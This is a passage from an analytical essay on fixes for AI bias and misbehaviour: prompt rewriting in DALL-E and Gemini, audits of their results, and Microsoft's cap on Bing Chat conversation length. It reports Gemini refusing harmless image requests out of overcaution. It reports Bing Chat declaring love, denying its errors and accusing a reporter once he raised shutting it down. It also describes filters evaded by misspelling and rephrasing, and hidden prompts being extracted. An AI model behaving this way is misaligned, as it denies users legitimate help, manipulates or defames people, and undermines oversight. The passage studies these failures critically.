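*q* is smaller than the share of prompts that OpenAI edits, because the model does not always follow the added words. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested this by adding such words to their own prompts. At least 9% of DALL-E 2's pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" showed white people, and 5% of those for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed women. If OpenAI edited 70% of the relevant prompts and the model followed the edit 90% of the time, *q* would be 0.63.

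An added word can also change things it does not mention. When Naik and Nushi asked DALL-E 2 for an announcer, it drew mostly men. Adding "female" produced women, but most of them were East Asian, and the set was less varied than the one for "male announcer". The pictures of women also looked less like real photographs. They scored 237 on a measure of distance from photos found by image search, where lower is better, while the pictures of men scored 164. For many other occupations, too, the pictures were better for the gender that the model already favoured. After OpenAI's change, pictures of women CEOs might therefore be more common but still less convincing than pictures of men.

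### Changing the training data instead

About three weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had described a repair to DALL-E 2 that changed *b* itself. Its filters for violent and sexual images had removed more images of women than of men from the training data, so OpenAI gave extra weight to some of the remaining pictures. It suspected that the filtering was uneven because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and because the filters' classifiers were themselves biased.

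OpenAI explains the method with cats and dogs. Suppose a collection has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so the model will draw too many cats. If every dog photo counts double during training, the model learns as though there were 50 of each.

Nobody can choose such weights by hand for hundreds of millions of pictures, so OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full collection, pictures of that kind are four times as common there as in the filtered data (0.8 divided by 0.2), so the picture receives a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the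 filter had thinned out.

The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, lowering the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 8.5%. After the reweighting, the ratio was within about 2% of its original value. These figures describe the captions, not the images the model generates. OpenAI also reports that, on the biased examples it had found earlier, the retrained model behaved much more like one trained on unfiltered data, but it gives no percentages.

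This repair passes the removal test, since the product contains no extra step to take away. But it addressed only the bias that OpenAI's own filters had added. OpenAI wanted the filtered model to be no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew more men than women for "a ceo". The company called bias in the original data a difficult problem and left it outside the scope of the work. A few weeks later, it added words to prompts to cover that bias.

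OpenAI could in principle have used weights for both. If women appeared in 20% of the CEO pictures, giving each of those a weight of 4 would bring them level with the men. But OpenAI would have needed to know who appeared in each picture, for every occupation and every group it cared about, and to choose a target for each. It would then have had to train the model again. Heavy weights might also have made the model copy its training pictures. Giving a picture a weight of 4 is like including it four times, and OpenAI had just found that near-duplicates led earlier models to copy. The repair was still possible, but it would not have been ready in time for the July launch.

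### What outside researchers measured

Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL-E after the change. When they entered occupations, the pictures showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which the researchers credited to OpenAI's "guardrails". They show examples from the first page of results but give no percentages for DALL-E. The high percentages in their paper, such as the 99% for software developers, all concern Stable Diffusion, which had no such rule.

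Fraser and colleagues generated their pictures in October 2022, also after the change. For "portrait of a person", DALL-E 2 still leaned towards men and lighter skin, though its pictures were less light-skinned than those of Stable Diffusion and a third generator, Midjourney. This is consistent with a patch that works some of the time. But the sample was only 24 pictures per system, and a system that generated men and women equally often would produce 15 or more men in about 15% of such samples.

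The same researchers found that all three systems associated "poor" with darker-skinned men. OpenAI's rule chose race and gender without regard to the adjective, so if the added words had always taken effect, "a poor person" and "a wealthy person" would have produced the same mix of people. By the formula, a difference between two prompts shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its original size. Since the association was still visible, *q* must have been well below 1, at least for these prompts. This result is also rough, because there were only 12 pictures for each adjective.

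In the largest study, *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues got very different results. In early 2023, months after OpenAI's change, they began asking DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 professions. An automatic captioning system then described each picture. DALL-E 2, the only one of the three systems with a diversity patch, had the most skewed results. Among the captions that mentioned gender, 20% of those for DALL-E 2 mentioned women, compared with 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 33% for version 2. Women made up 47% of the workers in these professions in US labour statistics.

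The researchers also checked this without having a computer decide who was a woman. They generated pictures from prompts that named a gender and ethnicity, sorted them into 24 groups by appearance, and counted how many of the profession pictures resembled groups where the word "woman" was prominent in the prompts.

| Professions, by share of women among US workers | US workers who are women | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
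|---|---|---|---|
| lowest fifth | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| second fifth | 26.5% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| middle fifth | 47.1% | 6.0% | 32.2% |
| fourth fifth | 68.4% | 21.6% | 54.3% |
| highest fifth | 86.8% | 56.3% | 83.0% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a working patch. If OpenAI chose "female" half the time, the added words would produce women in *q* × 50% of the pictures, even if the model never drew any without them. In the lowest fifth the total was 1.4%, so *q* could not have been above about 3%. The groups surely missed some women, but they can't have missed most of them, because the captions give a similar overall average. According to an MIT Technology Review article on the same research, quoted in *See how biased AI image models are*, DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director".

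Naik and Nushi's results support the same conclusion. They collected 50 pictures of people for each occupation and had human workers label them. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and it drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations. If the added words had taken effect in 60% of prompts and specified a Black person in 15% of those, a set of 50 would have contained four or five Black people on average, and fewer than one set in a hundred would have contained none. The skew sometimes went against white people, whose share of childcare workers, announcers, nurses and housekeepers was more than 50% below their share in US labour statistics.

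The most likely explanation is that these researchers used a version of DALL-E 2 without the patch. Both teams used the API, which lets other companies' software send prompts directly to the model. OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) mentions built-in filters for hate symbols and gore but not the diversity technique. Luccioni and colleagues note that they could not control for words that OpenAI might have added to their prompts. Alternatively, OpenAI may have weakened the technique by then, or the technique may not have detected that the researchers' prompts described people.

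If the API did lack the patch, these studies accidentally tested what happens when it is removed, and the old skew came back in full. They would also have tested whether the patch carried over to other products built on the model. Microsoft was building DALL-E into its Designer app and its Bing search engine, and other companies were using it for fashion design and wall art. Unless OpenAI or these companies added words to the prompts, their customers would have received the model's defaults. The 20% and 97% figures do not prove that adding words fails, because the words were probably not there.

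### Requests that the rule did not reach

OpenAI's rule applied to prompts that described a person without stating their race or gender. Bianchi and colleagues found several stereotypes in DALL-E that the rule did not cover. When asked for an African man standing next to a house, DALL-E drew simpler and more worn houses than when asked for an American man. When the prompt put both men next to one house, the house was American and in good condition. The prompts "a happy couple" and "a happy family" produced only couples who appeared to be a man and a woman. Pictures of ordinary household objects looked North American unless the prompt named another continent.

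The researchers suggest that occupations did better because computer scientists have studied bias in occupations most. A simpler explanation is that the rule could not help with the other prompts. "African man" already specifies a race and a gender, and a front door has neither. The rule may well have added "Asian" or "black" to a prompt for a happy couple, but that would not have changed the partners' sexes.

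Even an explicit request can fail. When asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL-E drew visibly disabled people who seemed to be listening to somebody else. When the prompt said "blonde" instead of "disabled", it drew the woman leading the meeting. The first prompt already contained the sort of word that OpenAI's rule would add, and the model still did not draw the scene. These are single examples, chosen because they are striking, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

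The opposite mistake is to add words where they don't belong. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people discussed pictures generated for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which his ethnicity had apparently changed, although the prompt specified it. One user thought it a poor example, and another had found that DALL-E followed explicit requests for Black characters without trouble. The evidence that DALL-E 2 made this mistake is therefore thin. But Baum and Villasenor noted in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) that attempts to reduce bias in generators such as DALL-E and Google's Gemini had sometimes added diversity where it was inappropriate.

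The sign pictures are a side effect of adding words to prompts. Someone who wanted a person with a blank sign, to fill in later, could get a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK".

### Was it worth doing?

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" in New Scientist. She argued that it made the system seem less biased without changing the culture that had produced the training data. That is true, but it would be equally true of a perfectly balanced training set, because no change to an image generator will alter who runs companies, at least not quickly. Her criticism applies more to OpenAI's announcement than to its method, because the announcement described an improvement in the pictures in terms that suggested the model itself had improved.

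Offert and Phan go further, writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They regard the fix as self-serving because it coincided with the product's commercial launch. They are right about where the change took place, since OpenAI left the model as it was and altered users' prompts. Some users on the forum objected for the same reason, saying that the company had changed their prompts without consent and should have built a better dataset.

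A prompt like "a CEO" doesn't specify the person's race or gender, so something has to determine them, just as a human illustrator would have to choose. Before July 2022, the training data determined them, and users could get a white man without asking for one. After the change, users could still specify the person they wanted, and the rule for adding words was meant to leave those prompts alone. It seems fair to say that OpenAI replaced one hidden default with another that was more varied but just as hidden.

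In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the change a band-aid that left the bias in the system, but also "better than nothing". She said one could argue that the output is what matters, because people never see the rest. Her concern was that people learn from the pictures who is supposed to be a scientist or a CEO.

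On that view, the number of pictures matters a great deal. By November 2022 users were making more than 4 million images a day. Suppose one in twenty showed a single person of unstated gender, and the unpatched model drew women in 20% of these. A patch with *q* at 0.6 would raise that to 38%, or 36,000 more pictures of women every day. A retrained model might have done better, but it would have arrived months later, and until then the share of women would have stayed at 20%.

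The argument applies only to the product itself. Naik and Nushi point out that developers also use what such models have learned for other tasks, such as classifying images or answering questions about them, and that better prompts don't help with those tasks. A company deciding whether a model is safe to build on needs to know *b*, which OpenAI's 12-fold figure doesn't help it determine.

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the secrecy prevented the public from judging the models and left people to speculate about what developers had done. OpenAI could have met this objection without retraining anything, by showing users the edited prompt and letting them switch off the added words. Researchers could then have tested the model with and without them.

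## What became of diversity instructions in later image generators

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI added a word or two to some prompts. When it launched DALL-E 3 in October 2023, it had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, rewrite the whole prompt. OpenAI could now instruct GPT-4 to add variety, so the additions could in principle depend on what the user had asked for.

### Rewriting in DALL-E 3

OpenAI first gave an early version to a small group of users. OpenAI reports that the people in their pictures were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe more varied people. DALL-E 2 had produced male CEOs, but most researchers had asked it for occupations, while these users requested whatever they chose.

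OpenAI also changed the training data. It loosened the broad filters that had reduced the number of pictures of women in DALL-E 2's data and relied more on narrow filters for the worst material. This lessened one cause of the bias, but OpenAI still said that the people the new model generated by default were disproportionately white, female and young.

OpenAI tested several versions of the rewriting step against its own idea of correct behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a second language model revise the prompt again raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, the smallest improvement it had tested, because a second revision would have made the product slower and more complex.

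Rewriting prompts also caused errors that appending words to them was unlikely to cause. ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park also changed the blurred scenery behind him.

*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reproduces a diversity instruction that users claim to have extracted from ChatGPT. It requires the language model to state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms" and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. OpenAI's published description is consistent with this text but doesn't confirm it.

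When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in the spring of 2024, they could compare its pictures with the prompts a language model had rewritten for it. The request "a group of rich people" became a description of "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. Without the words "a group of", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts gave an ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man. This amounts to a removal test in a working product, since the image model returned fully to its default when the language model left out the demographic words.

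A language model that rewrites prompts can also add stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts for people from various countries doing everyday things. The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of the rewritten prompts about cooking but in none of the original requests.

### Gemini's historical pictures

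Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of America's Founding Fathers and the Pope as people of colour. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reports that a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced what appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. The user had misspelled "soldier" to get past Gemini's content filters.

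Gemini also refused some requests, including one for a picture of a white family, on the grounds that it could not generate images that specify ethnicity or race. Yet it drew a Black family on request, according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. The refusal cited Gemini's "guidelines", but a chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence that such a rule exists, and a rule against specifying ethnicity or race would have blocked the picture of the Black family too.

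Google first apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" (Robertson, The Verge), but the criticism continued. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) names Elon Musk among those who called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers. Separately, the model had grown much more cautious than Google intended and had begun to treat harmless prompts as sensitive,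 which explains the refusals. Raghavan added that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

The pause stopped the false pictures of soldiers, but also every legitimate picture of a person.

### What Google disclosed about the method

Raghavan named the image model, Imagen 2, but did not say what method produced the variety. The word "tuning" is ambiguous, because engineers often use it to mean further training, but OpenAI used it in 2023 to mean editing the instructions that ChatGPT received.

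Most outside observers thought that Gemini was rewriting prompts. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database compared Gemini with DALL-E 2 and said that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also describes Gemini adding its own interpretation to a request before passing it to Imagen 2. The most direct evidence comes from Peter Gostev, an AI specialist who found a way to make Gemini reveal the prompt it submitted for an image. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that he saw explicit mentions of different ethnicities in Google's modified prompts.

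Gostev posted this about two weeks before the article on the pause, so he was not looking for an explanation of the scandal. Chatbots sometimes invent text when users ask for their hidden instructions, but prompt rewriting is the most likely explanation. Google could also have trained Gemini or Imagen 2 on examples with varied people, or done both. Google never confirmed any of these explanations, so the case does not prove that OpenAI's method failed at a second company.

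If the variety came from an instruction, Google could have deleted that instruction within hours, but this would have brought back Imagen 2's default output, which Google presumably did not want either. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives two reasons for rewriting prompts: a chatbot with users all over the world has no information about whom they expect to see, and its training data lacks diversity.

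### Why an instruction that suits "a doctor" fails for a soldier in 1943

Suppose a system varies the race and gender of the people it draws whenever a prompt states neither. Given the prompt "a doctor", it draws a Korean woman, and the picture is correct because a doctor can be a Korean woman.

"The Founding Fathers" doesn't state a race either, so the rule applies again. But the phrase refers to particular men, all of them white, so a picture that includes a Korean woman among them is wrong. A user leaves out the doctor's race because the doctor could be of any race, but leaves out the Founding Fathers' race because everybody knows it. A rule that only checks for missing words treats both omissions alike. To tell them apart, the system has to use knowledge about the world.

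The model's default for "a doctor" is too narrow, so every prompt that the rule changes brings the mix of pictures closer to the target. But every successful change to a picture of the Founding Fathers is an error, because the narrow default happens to be right there. Group pictures are more likely to contain an error. Even if the rule alters each figure with a probability of only 30%, a picture of five founders comes out entirely right 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). These mistakes also become more common as image models get better at following prompts, because they ignore fewer of the added words.

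Many prompts fall between these two. Baum and Villasenor mention street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, where a realistic picture should show some variety, but the mix of people should differ between the cities. A developer needs a different target for each place and period, which a simple exception for historical figures would not provide. Baum and Villasenor also note that Meta's image generator, like Google's, had drawn racially diverse Founding Fathers.

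### Measuring the cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o list historical events and the kinds of people who took part, then label those people's race or gender from Wikipedia passages. This gave 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

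For each case, the researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for the faces of representative participants. They then repeated the request with one of two diversity instructions. In one, they asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or the equivalent for gender. In the other, they stated that anyone could have the role, whatever their skin colour or gender. A classifier sorted each face into one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

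One of their scores counts how many of the seven groups a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is wrong about two groups and right about five, so it scores 71%. Because a clearly inaccurate picture can score fairly high, modest drops in the score matter more than they seem to. The excess diversity here is two groups out of seven, or 29%.

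| Race, results from Wan and colleagues | Largest group correct | Groups present correct | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, no instruction | 78.2% | 63.7% | below 26.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, diversity instruction | 76.1–77.4% | 58.6–60.8% | 26.7–28.2% |
| DALL-E 3, no instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| DALL-E 3, diversity instruction | 72.2–72.3% | 56.4–56.6% | 28.4–31.0% |
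| DALL-E 3, diversity instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 78.2–81.1% | 68.6–69.5% | 14.4–15.0% |

DALL-E 3 lost about eight points on the groups present, and Stable Diffusion lost three to five. One would expect this difference if DALL-E 3 follows instructions more closely, though the two models differ in many other ways. The instruction made DALL-E 3's pictures more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases, but in 63.8% of those it also made them less accurate. So about a third of the race cases gained diversity but lost accuracy, and about a fifth gained diversity without losing accuracy.

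Wan and colleagues summarise the effect on DALL-E 3 as a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity. That is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender. The race figures are the better guide, because the gender rise started from only 5.2% and the published gender results for one instruction are identical for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, probably through a copying error.

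DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without the instruction. Since OpenAI's system rewrites prompts, the "no instruction" pictures may already have had some diversity added. In that case, the study measured how much adding a second instruction to OpenAI's own reduced accuracy.

The researchers also tried giving a language model Wikipedia passages about who had taken part and having it add the facts to the prompt before the image was generated. With this step, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been with no diversity instruction. The test favours this method, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, through the same kind of search. Telling the language model to think step by step helped less. In some cases its reasoning stated that only men had been present but still included a plan to add women.

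This remedy still rewrites the prompt and leaves the image model unchanged. But it supplies the knowledge the simple rule lacked, so accuracy and variety need not always conflict. The study could not include Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate images of people.

### OpenAI's measurements in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, the same model that handled the conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two generators on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", which do not specify the person's race or gender.

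| Pictures of one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI called DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT for this comparison, so the DALL-E 3 results presumably reflect the prompt rewriting that OpenAI had tuned for diversity. If so, the patch did very little for pictures of individuals, as Baum and Villasenor had found with "a successful person". It worked better for groups, where 95% of prompts produced both genders at least once.

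GPT-4o improved much more on race than on gender. For 54% of prompts, all 20 of its pictures showed the same gender. If the system had added "man" or "woman" at random, and this had taken effect in at least a tenth of the pictures for every prompt, no more than about 36% of prompts would have produced pictures of only one gender. OpenAI was therefore not mixing genders evenly across all prompts, though it may have done so for some.

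OpenAI also tested prompts like "the founding fathers", where history determines who should appear. GPT-4o drew the expected people 97% of the time and DALL-E 3 92%. GPT-4o was therefore more accurate on these prompts as well as more varied on open-ended ones, which a blunt diversity instruction could not achieve. OpenAI wants the model to draw a historically inaccurate picture if a user explicitly asks for one.

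OpenAI acknowledged that the pictures still favoured men and lighter skin. It planned to add more diverse examples to the model's post-training, which would change the model itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 report in detail how often forbidden pictures get through, but neither measures the race or gender of people in ordinary pictures, so they don't show whether the plan worked.

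### Independent audits in 2025 and 2026

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts: "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model received each prompt 400 times. A classifier labelled 96.9% of the people in OpenAI's pictures and 95.9% of those in Google's as white. It labelled no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black.

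Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's result depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with "a human being" producing 99.2% men and "someone" producing 72.5% women.

The racial labels may overstate the uniformity. Google's pictures included many medium skin tones, and the classifier may have labelled some people white whom a viewer would not. Balestri attributes part of the darker colouring to make-up. The gender figures are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's model drew women in only 0.8% of its pictures of "a human being", and Google's drew men in only 0.5% of its pictures of "someone". Neither system could have been adding "man" and "woman" equally often unless the words almost never took effect.

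Like the researchers who tested DALL-E 2 in 2023, Balestri used the developers' APIs, so the results may not match what people see in ChatGPT or the Gemini app. But they show that two recent models had narrow defaults when no effective gender patch was in place. OpenAI's figure of 67% white for GPT-4o came from an earlier model and different prompts, so the results don't contradict it.

Studies of occupations found similar patterns. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) counted 156 Asian people and 21 other people of colour among 1,612 people DALL-E drew in science and technology jobs. Flux, another generator, drew no Asian people and 35 other people of colour in 819 images. All but two of those 35 appeared in response to English rather than German prompts. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports stereotyped genders and skin tones across several models, based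 on ten pictures per model for each of 12 occupations.

*How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (Mind the Product, 2026) reports a similar result from a small test of ChatGPT itself. In April 2026, ChatGPT drew one picture for each of 11 jobs, and nine showed white people. The other two showed an Asian line cook and a Latino janitor. With an added request to avoid stereotypes, ChatGPT drew a woman for at least ten of the jobs, usually with the same short dark hair and racially ambiguous features. One picture per job can't show how much the results vary between attempts, but the instruction seems to have replaced one default person with another.

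### A more varied model or a better prompt

Rewriting prompts still makes generated images more diverse. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with and without language models rewriting its prompts. With most of the language models, rewriting the job prompts raised the share of people of colour in the pictures from 25.4% to around 55%. For eight of the original prompts, none of the four pictures included a woman, and for four prompts, none included a man. After Claude rewrote the prompts, every one produced pictures of both women and men. The image model's weights were the same throughout, so the rewriting accounts for the whole improvement.

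The same instruction can have very different effects on different models. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that diversity prompts made images from Google's Imagen 4 much more varied but added little variety to those from DALL-E 3. Grok-2 often overcorrected and produced groups that were uniform in a new way. A developer who replaces the image model therefore has to test the old instruction again.

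Comparing one release with the next cannot show whether the model itself has improved. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) measured how attractive the faces made by 27 image generators were. Automated scores suggested that OpenAI's newer model generated less attractive faces than its predecessor, but the study could not determine whether the data, training, filtering or design was responsible. On both of the main automated measures, faces from all 27 generators scored as less attractive when the prompt specified "Black" than when it specified "White". A system could add "Black" to exactly the right share of prompts and still produce this difference.

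Testing a single model with and without the diversity instructions would distinguish between the two explanations, but the figures for GPT-4o describe only the finished system. By contrast, *Imagen 3*, Google's technical report on a later image model, describes the configuration Google tested and warns that products using the model may perform differently.

The comparison is also becoming harder to define. With DALL-E 3, one model wrote a description and another drew it, so a tester could read the text that passed between them. GPT-4o does both jobs, and the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 researches and develops a basic prompt before producing the picture. A tester can't simply remove a step that the model has learned to carry out itself. Outsiders can't go back to the older systems either. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI scheduled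 both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026.

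## Limiting the length of conversations: Bing Chat

Google had removed a label and OpenAI had added words to prompts, and both changes acted on one picture at a time. A chatbot can also go wrong gradually over a conversation. When Bing's chatbot did so in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023 as part of its Bing search engine, in a preview for people on a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March, and it could search the web and summarise the results. At first, chats had no length limit.

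### Love and insults in the first week

On the evening of 14 February, Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. He published the transcript, which contains 61 replies, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). In his 15th message he brought up psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that a person represses. In the 16th he asked the chatbot to describe its own shadow self and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied with a long list of wishes, including "I want to be alive".

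The 44th reply gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, an internal code name, and declared love for Roose. He answered that he was happily married, and the next reply contradicted him. He tried changing the subject to films and programming languages, but the replies kept returning to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, he got ordinary shopping advice, but two replies later the conversation ended on the subject of love.

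Microsoft already had a filter on the output. Three times, Roose saw a reply about destructive acts appear and then vanish, replaced by a short apology. After the first deletion, he asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and received a list that stayed on the screen. Like the deleted list, it included hacking and spreading misinformation.

Other testers found the chatbot hostile. The Associated Press describes a long conversation in which the chatbot denied making mistakes that the news agency had reported, compared AP reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. According to a radio interview on WFAE (2023), the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down.

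### How a long chat can change the replies

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its 15 February review of the first week, that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or let users provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company suspected that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

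Both causes are plausible given how Bing Chat produced each reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) states that the model received the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for the system prompt, each time. The model had no other record of the chat, so it had to use this text alone to distinguish the user's words from those of web pages and its own earlier replies.

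That gets harder as the text grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the metaprompt has 1,000 words, each user message 20 and each reply 180, leaving out search results. The metaprompt makes up 98% of the context when the model produces its first reply, 55% by the fifth and 25% by the 16th, when the model's own earlier replies make up 67%. By the 44th reply, the metaprompt makes up only 10%. A chatbot's own output can therefore quickly become most of its context, though these shares don't measure influence, because a model can give a short instruction more weight than its length suggests.

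Microsoft passed only the recent history to the model, so in a very long chat the oldest exchanges may drop out. The metaprompt's share of the model's input then stops falling, but the input no longer includes the polite opening of the conversation, only the later, stranger part.

The mirroring arises because a language model learns to continue text, and in human writing, angry messages tend to follow angry messages and confidences tend to follow confidences. When Roose wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot, its reply began by thanking him and returning the compliment. That reply became part of the context and made another affectionate reply more likely. A slight change of tone can grow this way without the user pushing any further.

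Repetition can reinforce itself in the same way. In Roose's transcript, 13 consecutive replies, the 46th to the 58th, end with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" The request about the rake broke the pattern for two replies, but the declarations of love were still in the context, and the last reply ended with the three questions again.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, gave a similar account of the chatbot's answers about itself. In replies reproduced in OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023), he wrote that Microsoft had not given the chatbot a backstory, so it made things up, and any earlier context could easily influence its answers.

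A long context can't be the whole cause of Bing Chat's insults, because ChatGPT also answered from the conversation so far, and the Associated Press found it far less likely to produce them. Something in Bing's model, its training or its instructions must have made it easier to lead into a quarrel. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the agency that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed the guardrails that OpenAI had built. Microsoft had not said that it removed any, so he was inferring this from the results. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length of the chat may have contributed but that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

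### Five turns and a fresh start

On Friday 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. The announcement, another of Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* posts, defines a turn as one user question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the chatbot asked the user to start a new topic, and the user could clear the context by clicking a broom icon.

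Clearing the conversation accounted for most of the cap's effect, because the first reply of a new session again drew mainly on the metaprompt. The model's weights stayed the same, so this was a symptom patch at the level of the model. Roose could no longer have reached the 16th or the 44th reply, but the cap did not stop a user from asking about the shadow self in the first message. The cap also counted turns rather than words, so a user could in principle have pasted a heated old conversation into a new session and restored much of its context in a single turn.

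A cap on chat length can reduce hostile replies even if long chats don't confuse the model. Suppose that each reply has a 2% chance of turning hostile, however long the chat has lasted, and that the chat stays hostile from then on. A 30-turn chat will contain 7.7 hostile replies on average. Six separate 5-turn chats will contain 1.8 in total, because each restart ends any run of hostile replies. So a drop in complaints after 17 February would not have confirmed Microsoft's diagnosis.

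The daily limit of 50 turns is harder to explain, and Microsoft gave no separate reason for it. A user's tenth session of the day starts from the same clean context as the first, so limiting the daily total does not reduce confusion or mirroring.

Microsoft justified the cap with usage data showing that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, adds a spokesperson's figure that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Neither percentage gives the share of conversations that went past 5 turns, which matters most for judging the cap.

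It is also unclear what Microsoft counted as a message. If questions and replies both count, 50 messages are 25 turns and 15 messages are 7 or 8 turns. If only the user's messages count, up to one in ten conversations reached the length at which Microsoft had said problems occurred.

Either way, 1% is not very rare in a product of this size. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 would have had 50 or more messages. In NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said there were a million testers by early March and called the bad conversations "literally a handful of examples". There could have been many long chats and only a handful of bad ones if most long chats went well. Or many may have gone badly and nobody published them.

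### Hostile replies in short chats

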